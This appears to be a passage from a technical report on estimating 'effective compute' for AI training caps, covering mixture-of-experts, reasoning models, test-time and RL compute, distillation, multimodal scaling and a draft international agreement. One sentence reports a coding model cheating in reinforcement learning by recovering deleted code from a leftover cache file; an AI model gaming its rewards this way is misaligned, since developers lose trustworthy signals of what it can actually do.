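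Researchers could use less compute by changing the reference while both kinds of model are still available, much as Byrne and colleagues linked the old SPEC tests to the new ones. They would train a standard mixture-of-experts design and a dense design at several budgets and record the gain at each. They would then measure later models against the standard mixture-of-experts design, from which those models should differ less than from a dense one. For example, at 10²² FLOP and a granularity of 12, the leverage formula implies that a model with an activation ratio of 1% needs about two-thirds as much compute as one with 3.1%, and a laboratory could check that without training a dense model.

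The link would have to be a curve, because the gain over a dense model changes with compute. Above the largest dense run, the curve would again be an extrapolation, and the scaling laws already differ by a factor of nearly four at 10²⁶ FLOP. A regulator could avoid that part of the uncertainty by restating the cap in the new unit, but would then have to choose a new number without knowing exactly what the old cap equals in that unit.

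## Reasoning-trained models

A reasoning-trained model's score on a test can vary widely with how long it reasons before answering, so any capability score or estimate of effective compute applies only to a particular amount of test-time compute. By contrast, the gain from a mixture-of-experts design depends on training compute and is fixed for any one model once training ends.

### Learning from checkable problems

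Developers start with a base model already trained on text and give it problems whose answers a program can check. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes the procedure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning-trained model. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for separating its reasoning from the answer. Developers gave it no worked solutions at this stage, but it learned to reconsider its steps and try other approaches.

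The model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the better ones more likely. The adjustment for answer i depends on its reward r relative to the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, and two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets an adjustment of +1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every adjustment is zero and the model learns nothing from them, so the base model must already succeed some of the time.

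In programming, software tests can check a model's work. *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that the company Cursor had an AI agent delete a feature from a working program, then rewarded its coding model, Composer 2.5, for rebuilding it. The model sometimes cheated, for example by recovering deleted details from a leftover cache file. A single attempt could be hundreds of thousands of tokens long.

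A model performs about two operations per active parameter for every token it writes, so it uses more computation on a longer answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, describes accuracy as a function of a weighted sum of log training compute and log test-time compute. A scale based on training compute leaves out the second term. This omission caused little error while models wrote answers of similar length, but reasoning-trained models can write ten or twenty times as much as their predecessors.

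### An estimate of about ten

OpenAI released its first reasoning-trained model, o1, in September 2024. It did far better on science and mathematics tests than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, although it probably took less than 20% more training compute. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated how much more pre-training compute (compute for the initial training on text) GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They used the imputation method, fitting a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) of benchmark score against pre-training compute to one model family, such as OpenAI's GPT models. They then divided the imputed compute, C′, by the training compute of the reasoning-trained model's non-reasoning counterpart.

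Suppose the curve passes through 50% at 10²⁵ FLOP and the log-odds of a correct answer rise by 1.15 for each tenfold increase in compute. A reasoning-trained model that scores 75% has log-odds of 1.10, so C′ is 10^(25 + 1.10/1.15), or about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If its counterpart used 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain is a factor of 9. But if the counterpart scored 60%, above the curve's 50%, its score corresponds to 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Reasoning would then account for a factor of only 4, and the remaining factor of 2.3 would come from whatever made the counterpart score above the curve.

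The estimated gain for o1 at its high setting was about 9 on GPQA Diamond. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value near 10. Ho and Berg think this is plausibly larger than the gain from the transformer or from mixture-of-experts. However, it is about equal to the 9.6 that the 2024 regression gave for the transformer, and far below the 352 that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from experiments.

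The gain from reasoning varies a lot between benchmarks. With its largest thinking budget, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice mathematics competition, as on GPQA Diamond. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement. Scores barely improved on one benchmark where models guess where a photograph was taken and another where they write fiction. Reasoning training needs answers that are easy to check, and most benchmarks have them, so the average across benchmarks probably overstates the gain on other work.

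Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Ho and Berg could separate the gain from training from the gain from longer thinking. They divided the total gain with extended thinking by the gain without it and found that the two contributed about equally. For a total gain of 10, each contributes a factor of roughly 3.2.

This split probably attributes too much to training. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its presumed base. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord plotted the same data against the number of tokens and found the older model only slightly below the newer one's trend line. Ord says accuracy on such tests often rises from 20% to 80% when a model writes 100 times as many tokens. At that rate, doubling or tripling the tokens would add 9 to 14 percentage points without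 any improvement in reasoning.

Ho and Berg also doubt some of their pairs. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may differ from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in more than reasoning. The industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) report that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, which would support the OpenAI pairs. The curve is probably too steep, like the slope that Ho and colleagues fitted to all models. If so, the estimated gain is too small. C′ may also describe a model nobody could train, since there may not be enough text for a much larger run.

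### Why the large regression left these models out

Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning-trained models, including o1, from their 809-model regression. They had no data on the compute these models used while reasoning, and they thought that counting only training compute would bias the comparison. When they included the ten models, the shares of variation due to compute, developer and release period did not change. The estimated contribution of scale to progress among the best models fell, but scale remained the largest cause.

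That is expected with only ten models in a sample of more than 800. They are too few to affect the averages, but they are among the best models, which matter most to a training cap. With inference data, Mertens and colleagues could extend the regression, but they would need separate terms for training compute and test-time compute, because a FLOP used in training has a very different effect from a FLOP used on one answer.

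### The gain as a surface

Let T be the number of tokens a model writes per answer, and let R equal 1 for a reasoning-trained model and 0 otherwise. The capability regression becomes

S = a + β log₁₀ C + γ log₁₀ T + δR + error

If the reference model writes T₀ tokens, the compute-equivalent gain is

C′/C = 10^(δ/β) × (T/T₀)^(γ/β)

The exponent γ/β converts a multiple of test-time compute into the equivalent multiple of training compute. Ord cites two estimates, one of them from board games, that 1,000 times as much test-time compute has the same effect as about 100 times as much training compute, which makes the exponent about 2/3. Ho and Berg's even split implies a lower value. Extended thinking multiplied Claude's tokens by 10 to 20 and the gain by about 3.2, which gives an exponent of 0.4 to 0.5.

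The next table takes a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and assumes that reasoning training alone gives a gain of 3.

| Tokens per answer, relative to the reference | Effective compute, exponent 0.45 | Effective compute, exponent 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10 times | 8.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 100 times | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 6.5 × 10²⁵ |

A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP on effective compute would allow this model at the reference length but not at 100 times that length. At 10 times the reference length, whether the cap would allow it depends on the exponent.

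Even this equation is too simple, because it assumes that reasoning training helps by the same amount at every answer length. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained small models by reinforcement learning with a fixed limit on answer length. Any answer that hit the limit without finishing earned no reward. The table shows one model, Qwen3.5-4B, before and after training with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. The scores are for problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

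| Tokens allowed in the test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% |

The same training improved the score by 41 points at 8,000 tokens and reduced it by 22 points at 64,000. The compute-equivalent gain relative to the original model would be well above 1 at 8,000 tokens and below 1 at 64,000. The trained model had learned to write short answers and used few of the additional tokens.

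Part of the improvement at 8,000 tokens came from finishing within the limit, which the original model hit on 95% of the AIME problems. The later loss was also much smaller on other tests, where another version trained with the same limit finished 2 points behind the original on GPQA Diamond and 1 point behind on a programming test. These were small models with deliberately tight limits, so the reversal may be weaker in leading models. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that raising the training limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but led to better final results.

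A developer can also use the same number of tokens in different ways. 100,000 tokens could go to one long chain of reasoning, ten shorter answers and a vote among them, or a search that abandons unpromising lines early. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) argues that these methods fail in different ways, and that a single "budget" hides the differences.

### Three ways to handle test-time compute

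A regulator could fix a token budget and test every model at that length. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a simple way to do this, called budget forcing. To shorten a response, the tester inserts the marker that ends the model's reasoning, which forces the model to answer. To lengthen it, the tester removes that marker and adds the word "Wait", which prompts the model to continue.

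Cutting a model's reasoning short works better than extending it. When Zavidnyi and colleagues forced the original Qwen model to answer after 4,000 tokens, its accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose by 56 points, because it had usually run out of tokens before answering. When they made a trained model continue, its AIME score with a 64,000-token limit didn't change. A test with a fixed budget should therefore force an answer when the budget runs out, or it will penalise wordy models. The budget should also be in FLOP instead of tokens, since 10,000 tokens from a model with 37 billion active parameters take as much compute as 92,500 tokens from one with 4 billion. Whatever the budget, users who exceed it may get capabilities that the test didn't measure.

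Another option is to estimate γ and treat test-time compute as one more characteristic in the regression. The best data for this come from Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), who ran 11 models at several thinking levels on *GIM*, a benchmark of 820 problems. They treated each combination of model and level as a separate test-taker and used a capability equation much like Zhu's. Several models gained 0.6 to 0.9 log-odds units between the low and high levels, as much as the gap between two leading models.

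Comparing a model with itself at different thinking settings holds its training compute, data and developer constant. This removes the selection bias that Whitfill found in comparisons between models, so γ could be one of the more reliable coefficients in the regression. A straight line in log T would still be wrong at the top of the range, where GPT-5.4 Pro gained only 0.01 from its highest setting. The effect also depends on the task. Going from low to medium thinking added 0.42 on spatial and intuitive problems and 0.17 on problems about following constraints.

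The tester must also set the thinking level. Patel and colleagues found that models write more on harder problems, so a regression on the tokens each model happened to use could make long answers look harmful. Commercial settings such as "high" have no common definition, so someone has to record the tokens or FLOP behind each one.

The remaining option is to report a range, with one effective compute figure for each of several budgets. Zavidnyi and colleagues recommend publishing accuracy and answer length this way. Unlike a figure for a single budget, a range shows when the ranking of two models reverses as the budget changes, as it does in the AIME table.

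The top of the range matters most for a cap on what models can do, because a user who wants the strongest performance will choose the longest setting. The top is fairly well defined if the score has stopped rising by then; otherwise, the figure is only a minimum and depends on how much the tester was willing to spend. A fixed budget is more useful for comparing training methods, and the regression is useful mainly for estimating scores at budgets that nobody tested.

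### Counting the compute used in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also makes training compute harder to count. The model must generate answers before it can learn from them, which takes about 2N operations per token on top of the usual 6N for learning, where N is the number of active parameters. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) counts both, for a total of 8N. For a model with 37 billion active parameters and a trillion generated tokens, that is 3.0 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with 2.2 × 10²³ if only the 6N is counted. Answers that the developer discards still take 2N per token to generate. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) also counts the compute used to judge answers, which can be large when another model judges them.

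Reinforcement learning used to be a small part of total training compute. Khatri and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. That percentage appears to be a share of chip time rather than operations. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 5% to 20% of peak speed during reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% during pre-training. At the midpoints of those ranges, reinforcement learning would have used about 1.9% as many operations as pre-training.

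The share of training compute used after pre-training has grown quickly. OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pre-training cost. A chart from xAI, which Ord reproduces, suggests that Grok 4 used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Post-training for Cursor's Composer 1.5 used more compute than the base model's pre-training, according to the agency Digital Applied.

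Ho and Berg could ignore this compute because it was small. For a model like Grok 4, dividing C′ by the base model's compute instead of the model's total compute would roughly double the gain. Cursor built Composer 2.5 from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot, so counting only Cursor's own compute would miss all of the pre-training.

Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 GPU-hours to study how performance grows with this compute. They fitted

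R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R is the share of validation problems the model solves, R₀ is its starting value, A is its ceiling, and C is the compute used for reinforcement learning. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible improvement, and B controls how steeply R rises. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-hour run closely predicted the second half.

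Different training recipes had different ceilings. Higher numerical precision in one part of the calculation raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. Suppose both versions start at 0.20, with a B of 2 and the same C_mid. The version with the lower ceiling then needs 2.3 times as much compute to solve half of the problems and 4.4 times as much to solve 51.5%. Above 52%, the gain is undefined, as it would be for an LSTM that had stopped improving.

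The gain from reinforcement learning also depends on the base model. A mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters overtook a dense model with 8 billion after a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush reports that Cursor similarly found that a lower pre-training loss led to better results from reinforcement learning. Two models with the same total compute can therefore perform differently because their developers divided it differently between pre-training and reinforcement learning. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) also argues that developers who expect to sample many answers at test time should train for longer than the usual compute-optimal rules recommend.

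### Ord's argument that users pay for the gain

Ord argues that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to use long answers, so most of the improvement requires extra compute each time the model runs. The evidence starts with two charts that OpenAI published with o1, each covering a hundredfold increase in compute. More test-time compute raised accuracy on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. With half the slope, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more test-time compute.

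Later models fit the pattern. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score. Ord combines this with the exchange rate for pre-training and estimates that a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning improves performance about as much as a hundredfold increase in pre-training.

On those figures, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute has about the same effect as a 2.2-fold increase in pre-training compute. When reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute, total training compute grows by only 9%, so the compute-equivalent gain roughly doubles. Once reinforcement learning compute equals pre-training compute, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and the compute-equivalent gain falls by about 60%. If Ord is right, a large part of the gain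 from early reasoning training came from starting with almost no reinforcement learning, and a regulator should not project it forward.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning pays off largely through longer answers but disputes the 10,000-fold figure. That figure rests on a few points read from charts, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the axes of the original version. Training methods have probably improved since then. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of an older one. Reinforcement learning can also enable a model to do some tasks that the earlier model could not do with an answer of any length, and no exchange rate exists for those tasks.

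Epoch AI also argues that the cost to users is temporary. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI's overall estimate that costs fall about 5- to 10-fold a year matches that of Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues.

The two positions are easier to reconcile for effective compute than for business costs. Ord describes what the best models need when they appear, and Epoch AI describes how later models reach the same level more cheaply. A cheaper later model does not change the effective compute of an earlier one. But cheaper chips let users run the earlier model for longer, which can raise the top of its effective compute range after release. The price of a completed task, which Zhu tried to measure, would reflect both cheaper models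 and cheaper chips.

### Passing reasoning to smaller models

A developer can skip most of the reinforcement learning by distilling a model that has already had it, which means training a smaller model on its written reasoning. *DeepSearch* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, averages 29.1 on a set of mathematics tests, while a model of the same size distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averages 49.5.

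Training the student can take very little compute. Training a student of this size on a million solutions of 5,000 tokens each would take about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, not counting its pre-training. Pre-training DeepSeek-V3, the base of the R1 models, took about 70,000 times as much. A count of only the student's training compute would therefore miss nearly all the computation behind its reasoning. Adding the teacher's full compute for every student would overstate the total, since one teacher can be used to train thousands of students with little extra compute.

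The imputation method avoids that choice because it starts from the student's score, but it may overestimate the student's effective compute. Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so testing them on unfamiliar tasks is more important than it is for conventionally trained models.

Distillation may also help explain some very high estimates of progress. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that the least training compute used to reach a given level of capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, compared with about threefold in older data on pre-training. Small distilled models and models that write long answers would both lower this minimum. MIRI forecasts a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80%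 interval of 2- to 200-fold.

Distillation also makes it harder to find reference models without reasoning training. Ho and Berg point out that DeepSeek partly distilled DeepSeek-V3, the apparent non-reasoning counterpart of DeepSeek-R1, from an earlier version of R1. Comparing the two would understate the gain from reasoning training, because V3 already has some of it. The indicator R cannot simply be 0 for such a model, and a developer who doesn't disclose its training data may be the only one who knows the right value. Older models avoid this problem, but a comparison with them would mix the gain from reasoning training with several years of general progress.

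## Models for images, sound, video and robot control

Reasoning-trained models still answer in text, so they can take the same tests as older models, but image generators and robot controllers can't. If every model in the base period reads and writes only text, none has a score for drawing a picture or lifting a box, and the capability regression has no data on how such a score rises with compute. Entering zero for the older models doesn't help, because zero is minus infinity on the log-odds scale, and a text model would then need infinite compute to match even a poor image generator.

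A regulator who wants a single figure for effective compute has to assume how much skill with images or robot control is worth relative to skill with text. The problem is much smaller for models that take in images but answer in text.

### A separate scaling law for each kind of data

Loss might seem to offer a common measure, since many of these models learn by predicting the next piece of data, whatever the data are. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained transformers on images, video and mathematics problems, among other data. Each kind followed the same type of curve:

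L = L∞ + (C₀/C)^α

Here L∞ is the irreducible loss (the floor), C₀ is a constant, and α sets how fast the rest of the loss falls. The last column of the table follows from α.

| Data | Floor, L∞ | α | Compute multiple that halves the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.13 | 0.19 | 38 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.21 | 0.10 | 1,024 |
| Video | 0.95 | 0.14 | 141 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.14 | 0.17 | 59 |

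They give an exponent of 0.048 for language. They could not estimate a floor for the loss, so this exponent describes the whole loss and is not directly comparable with the others.

Losses are even harder to compare, because loss is an average over tokens, and a token can be a piece of a word, the brightness of one colour in a pixel or a code for a whole patch of an image. Henighan and colleagues encoded the same 64 × 64 images with either 256 or 1,024 tokens each. The loss floor per token was 4.09 with 256 tokens and 3.17 with 1,024. Multiplying by the number of tokens reverses the order, giving a floor per image of about 1,050 with 256 tokens and 3,250 with 1,024.

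Newer studies also report losses that can't be compared across kinds of data. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, ran 268 experiments with mixture-of-experts models and estimated that the lowest achievable loss is 1.91 for text, 4.36 for audio and 5.67 for images. A loss of 4 would therefore be poor for text and impossible for images. They expect their coefficients to depend on how they cut each kind of data into tokens. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, trained models that produce both text and images, with a different loss formula for each. The text loss depends on the probability the model gave to the correct token, while the image loss is a squared error.

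*Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that scaling exponents depend mainly on the task and the data, while architecture mainly shifts the starting point of the curve. If so, a fixed multiplier could describe a new architecture within one kind of data but could not convert between kinds. However, LSTMs and transformers had different exponents on the same text, which is evidence against a fixed multiplier even within one kind of data.

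### Text models with image input

A model that reads images but writes only text can take every test that a text model can. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models, most of them from scratch on images and text together. As training compute C grew, loss fell in proportion to C^−0.042 on plain text, C^−0.046 on documents that mix text with pictures and C^−0.061 on image captions. The average exponent, −0.049, is almost the same as GPT-3's −0.048 on text.

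Shukor and colleagues also compared two designs. An early-fusion model feeds patches of the image straight into the main transformer. A late-fusion model first passes the image through a separate network, called an encoder, whose operations must be added to the compute count. The two designs reached similar losses with the same compute, apart from a slight advantage for early fusion in small models, so the compute-equivalent gain of one over the other is close to 1. Mixture-of-experts versions did better than dense ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Tian and colleagues found that it widened for text models. Shukor and colleagues tried only one mixture-of-experts configuration, with one of eight experts active, which may explain the difference.

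*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more compute a model needs to reach a given loss on text when its training also includes images. The mixed models were trained on text plus multimodal tokens (images with their accompanying text) equal to 10%, 20% or 30% of the number of text tokens. To match the loss of a text-only model on plain text, they needed 4.7%, 9.8% and 16.9% more total compute, respectively. A model trained on the 30% mixture with 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore have about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute on text, before any other adjustment. The fit assumes that all the mixtures share one loss floor and one scaling exponent, so the factor for each mixture is the same at every scale. Even if the factor varies somewhat with scale, the correction is small compared with the factors of 3 to 10 for mixture-of-experts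 designs or reasoning training.

That figure leaves out the value of the model's ability to see. *More Than Seeing* (2026) uses a method that could help. It measures loss only on text tokens, once with the pictures in place and once with their content removed. The difference between the two losses gives the value of seeing in the same unit as text loss, but it may not convert into compute, because no amount of training lets a text-only model see.

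Khandelwal and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that image input and image output need separate treatment. In their law, adding another kind of data multiplies the effective amount of image data by exp(v × h), where h is the added data's share of all tokens and v is positive if that data helps and negative if it harms. For text, v was +0.40 for describing images and −0.72 for generating them. If half of the tokens are text, a given amount of image data is worth 22% more for describing images and 30% less for generating them.

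### Help and interference between kinds of data

Training on several kinds of data also changes how well a model learns each one. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, covered seven kinds of data, including speech, code and molecules, in over 250 experiments. For a model trained equally on kinds i and j, they fitted

L = ½(Lᵢ + Lⱼ) − S + A/N^α + B/D^β

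Lᵢ and Lⱼ are the losses of models trained on only one kind of data. S is the most that training on both kinds can lower the loss, and the last two terms are the loss added by competition between them, which shrinks as the model and its data grow. The combined model does worse than two separate ones until it reaches a certain size, after which it does better.

"Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models" predicted when a model trained on both speech and text would achieve a lower loss than the average of two models trained on each separately. It estimated that reaching this point with the least compute would take 28.35 billion parameters and 45.12 billion tokens, or about 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. A model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens, then passed the point as predicted. A regulator who had tested only small models would have concluded that adding speech wastes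 compute. The paper's equation also gives the speech and text losses equal weight, which is itself a choice because the two losses are not comparable.

More recent studies disagree about whether training on images helps a model with text. According to Khandelwal and colleagues, adding 100 billion image tokens to a trillion text tokens cancels the benefit of about 51 billion of the text tokens. Wu and colleagues' results imply that image data help slightly, because the mixed models needed 5% to 10% less compute on text itself. Tong and colleagues found that adding video slightly improved text prediction, while adding captioned images made it worse. They attribute the decline to the wording of captions, which differs from ordinary text. At 10²¹ FLOP, their dense combined model was slightly better at text than a text-only model and slightly better at images than an image-only model.

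These effects are mostly modest. The larger uncertainty is how to value the new output at all.

### Linking through shared tasks

One solution is to find tasks that both kinds of model can attempt and use them as anchor benchmarks. Some robot control tasks are suitable because a language model can write code that moves a robot. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two hands and a head camera. The ten tasks include playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus, carrying a box to a shelf and loading a dishwasher. A model gets five practice episodes per task and may keep only the notes and code it writes. It then faces ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

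OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Some tasks were much too easy or too hard to distinguish between models. Every model walked to its goal in every navigation episode, no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and only five dishes ended up in the rack in 90 attempts. The abacus and a chess puzzle are more promising as links, since they combine reasoning that a text model can do with movements that it can't.

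The test has so far been run only on language models, and it would also have to be run on a dedicated robot model. A text-only model from the base period could not use the camera, so the link would need two steps, from text models to models with image input and from those to robot models. If each step is uncertain by a factor of 3 and the errors are independent, the full link is uncertain by a factor of about 4.7.

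Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) shows that the second step is possible. Its index rates language models and dedicated robot models on one scale, where a 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark by ten. Among 21 language models, the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.81 with scores on coding tests, which suggests that they could be used to link robot control to text.

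Playground fitted the relation between coding and robot control to models released before October 2026, but it stopped holding within weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra, released that November, had a robot rating 382 points above what its coding scores predicted, or about nine times the predicted odds. Claude Fable 5.2 was 190 points above its prediction. Also adjusting for a general intelligence index hardly changed either figure. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the average coding percentile rose by 7 and the robot rating by 317 points, compared with 20 and 70 from Google's Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon.

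Playground suggests that developers may have begun to train their models specifically for robots, although its public data are not enough to confirm this. If that is right, a regulator who used the old relation to convert robot ratings into text capability would greatly overestimate GPT-6.2 Astra's effective compute on text.

The result also depends on how the model controls the robot. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page reports that language models mostly fail when they must control a robot's joints directly, but complete real tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller. A linking test would have to use the same control method for every model, and its designers would have to decide whether to count the controller's training compute.

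### One model under two sets of weights

Another solution is to measure each kind of output on its own scale and combine the results with weights. Take as the reference a pair of transformers, one for text and one for 32 × 32 images, each trained with the same compute as the new model. Let dⱼ be the fall in the natural logarithm of the loss that the new model achieves on data of kind j, αⱼ the reference's exponent and wⱼ the weight. Extra compute lowers the reference's weighted loss at a rate of Σ wⱼαⱼ, so the gain is

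C′/C = exp(Σ wⱼdⱼ / Σ wⱼαⱼ)

Suppose a new model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has a text loss 2% below the reference and a reducible image loss 20% below it. Exponents from Henighan and colleagues, 0.048 for text and 0.10 for images, give the following results.

| Weight on text | Weight on images | Compute-equivalent gain | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.5 | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 90% | 10% | 2.1 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
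| 50% | 50% | 5.2 | 5.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 0% | 100% | 9.3 | 9.3 × 10²⁴ |

The same model, with the same measured performance, would comply with a cap of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on effective compute if text had 90% of the weight, but exceed it if the weights were equal. The text exponent also describes the whole loss, while the image exponent describes only the reducible part, so how a researcher treats the irreducible loss acts as another, hidden weight.

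A price index covering different kinds of AI service, such as the OECD's, can in principle weight each kind by what customers spend on it, but estimates of effective compute have no such source of weights. Tong and colleagues gave the image loss three times the weight of the text loss, but they chose those weights to keep training stable. Khandelwal and colleagues weighted text, images and audio equally in an example with 15 trillion training tokens. The best mixture under those weights, which few chatbot developers would choose, used only 9.7 trillion of the 15 trillion available text tokens and repeated the audio data more than five times.

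A regulator could instead set the weights by danger, for example by giving images no weight in a cap meant to limit hacking, but a regression can't determine those weights. A model that produces only images has no text score, so the formula doesn't apply to it unless the regulator drops text from the weights.

### Separate limits

The remaining solution is to give each kind of output its own reference architecture and limit, much as price statisticians add a revolutionary good to an index as a separate item. This matches how researchers already work. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) fits a separate curve of loss against compute for each training objective. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page lists MMMU Pro, a test of questions about images, outside its main intelligence index.

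Separate limits avoid the need to divide a combined model's training compute between text and images. Any such division would be arbitrary because the same parameters often serve several purposes. Tong and colleagues found that their model used nearly the same experts to describe images as to generate them. The imputation method would take their combined model's image figure from the line for image-only models and its text figure from the line for text-only models.

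Reference models for different modalities would need different training recipes. For dense models, Tong and colleagues found that the best number of parameters grows with training compute C as C^0.47 for text and C^0.37 for images, so more of any extra compute should go into data for images than for text. Khandelwal and colleagues found that training on audio should instead use larger models.

Separate limits have two weaknesses. A model could stay below every limit and still be dangerous because it combines abilities, such as planning an attack in text and carrying it out with a robot. There is also no history to guide the first limit for a new kind of output. An old cap on text models doesn't show how much image or robot capability the people who set it would have accepted.

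For a text model with added image input, the text scale with a correction of several percent is good enough. For a model that produces only a new kind of output, separate limits are the easiest of the three solutions to defend, because one of the others depends on a link that can break within weeks and the other on weights that can't be estimated from the data. Until researchers have trained enough models of the new kind to fit a reference line, a regulator would have to rely on a limit in raw FLOP.

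## Applying an estimated factor to a training cap

No treaty yet limits training compute, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a detailed draft of one. It was written at MIRI, a research institute that wants governments to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans until they know how to make it safe. The draft's limits are in raw FLOP, so it is a good test case for what would change if a regulator converted them into effective compute.

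### The draft agreement

The rules depend on the size of the training run:

- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they must submit their code, their data and an estimate of the compute in advance. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.
- Post-training is illegal above 10²³ FLOP.

The post-training rule covers any model that predates the agreement. Developers have already published the weights of many models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments can't stop people from using those models, but Scher and colleagues think governments can prevent large modifications to them.

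The United States and China would form an Executive Council, and a Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work. The technical body could propose new thresholds, which either country could veto. If waiting would create a security risk, the technical body's director-general could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The technical body could also test models trained within the limits to see whether the thresholds need revision.

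Scher and colleagues expect better methods to weaken any fixed limit. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, and they give the transformer's 7.2-fold saving as an example of a sudden jump. Their main response is to stop such progress instead of correcting for it. Their draft agreement restricts research that would greatly reduce the compute needed for general-purpose AI, limits runs above 10²² FLOP to a list of approved techniques, and counts architectures among the methods it controls. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that developers could keep using algorithms that existed before the agreement, while using a newer one would be a sign of illegal research.

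The low thresholds also leave some room for progress before the agreement starts, and MIRI imagines that starting it would take one or two years. At a threefold improvement a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would by then match a run of 3 × 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the older methods.

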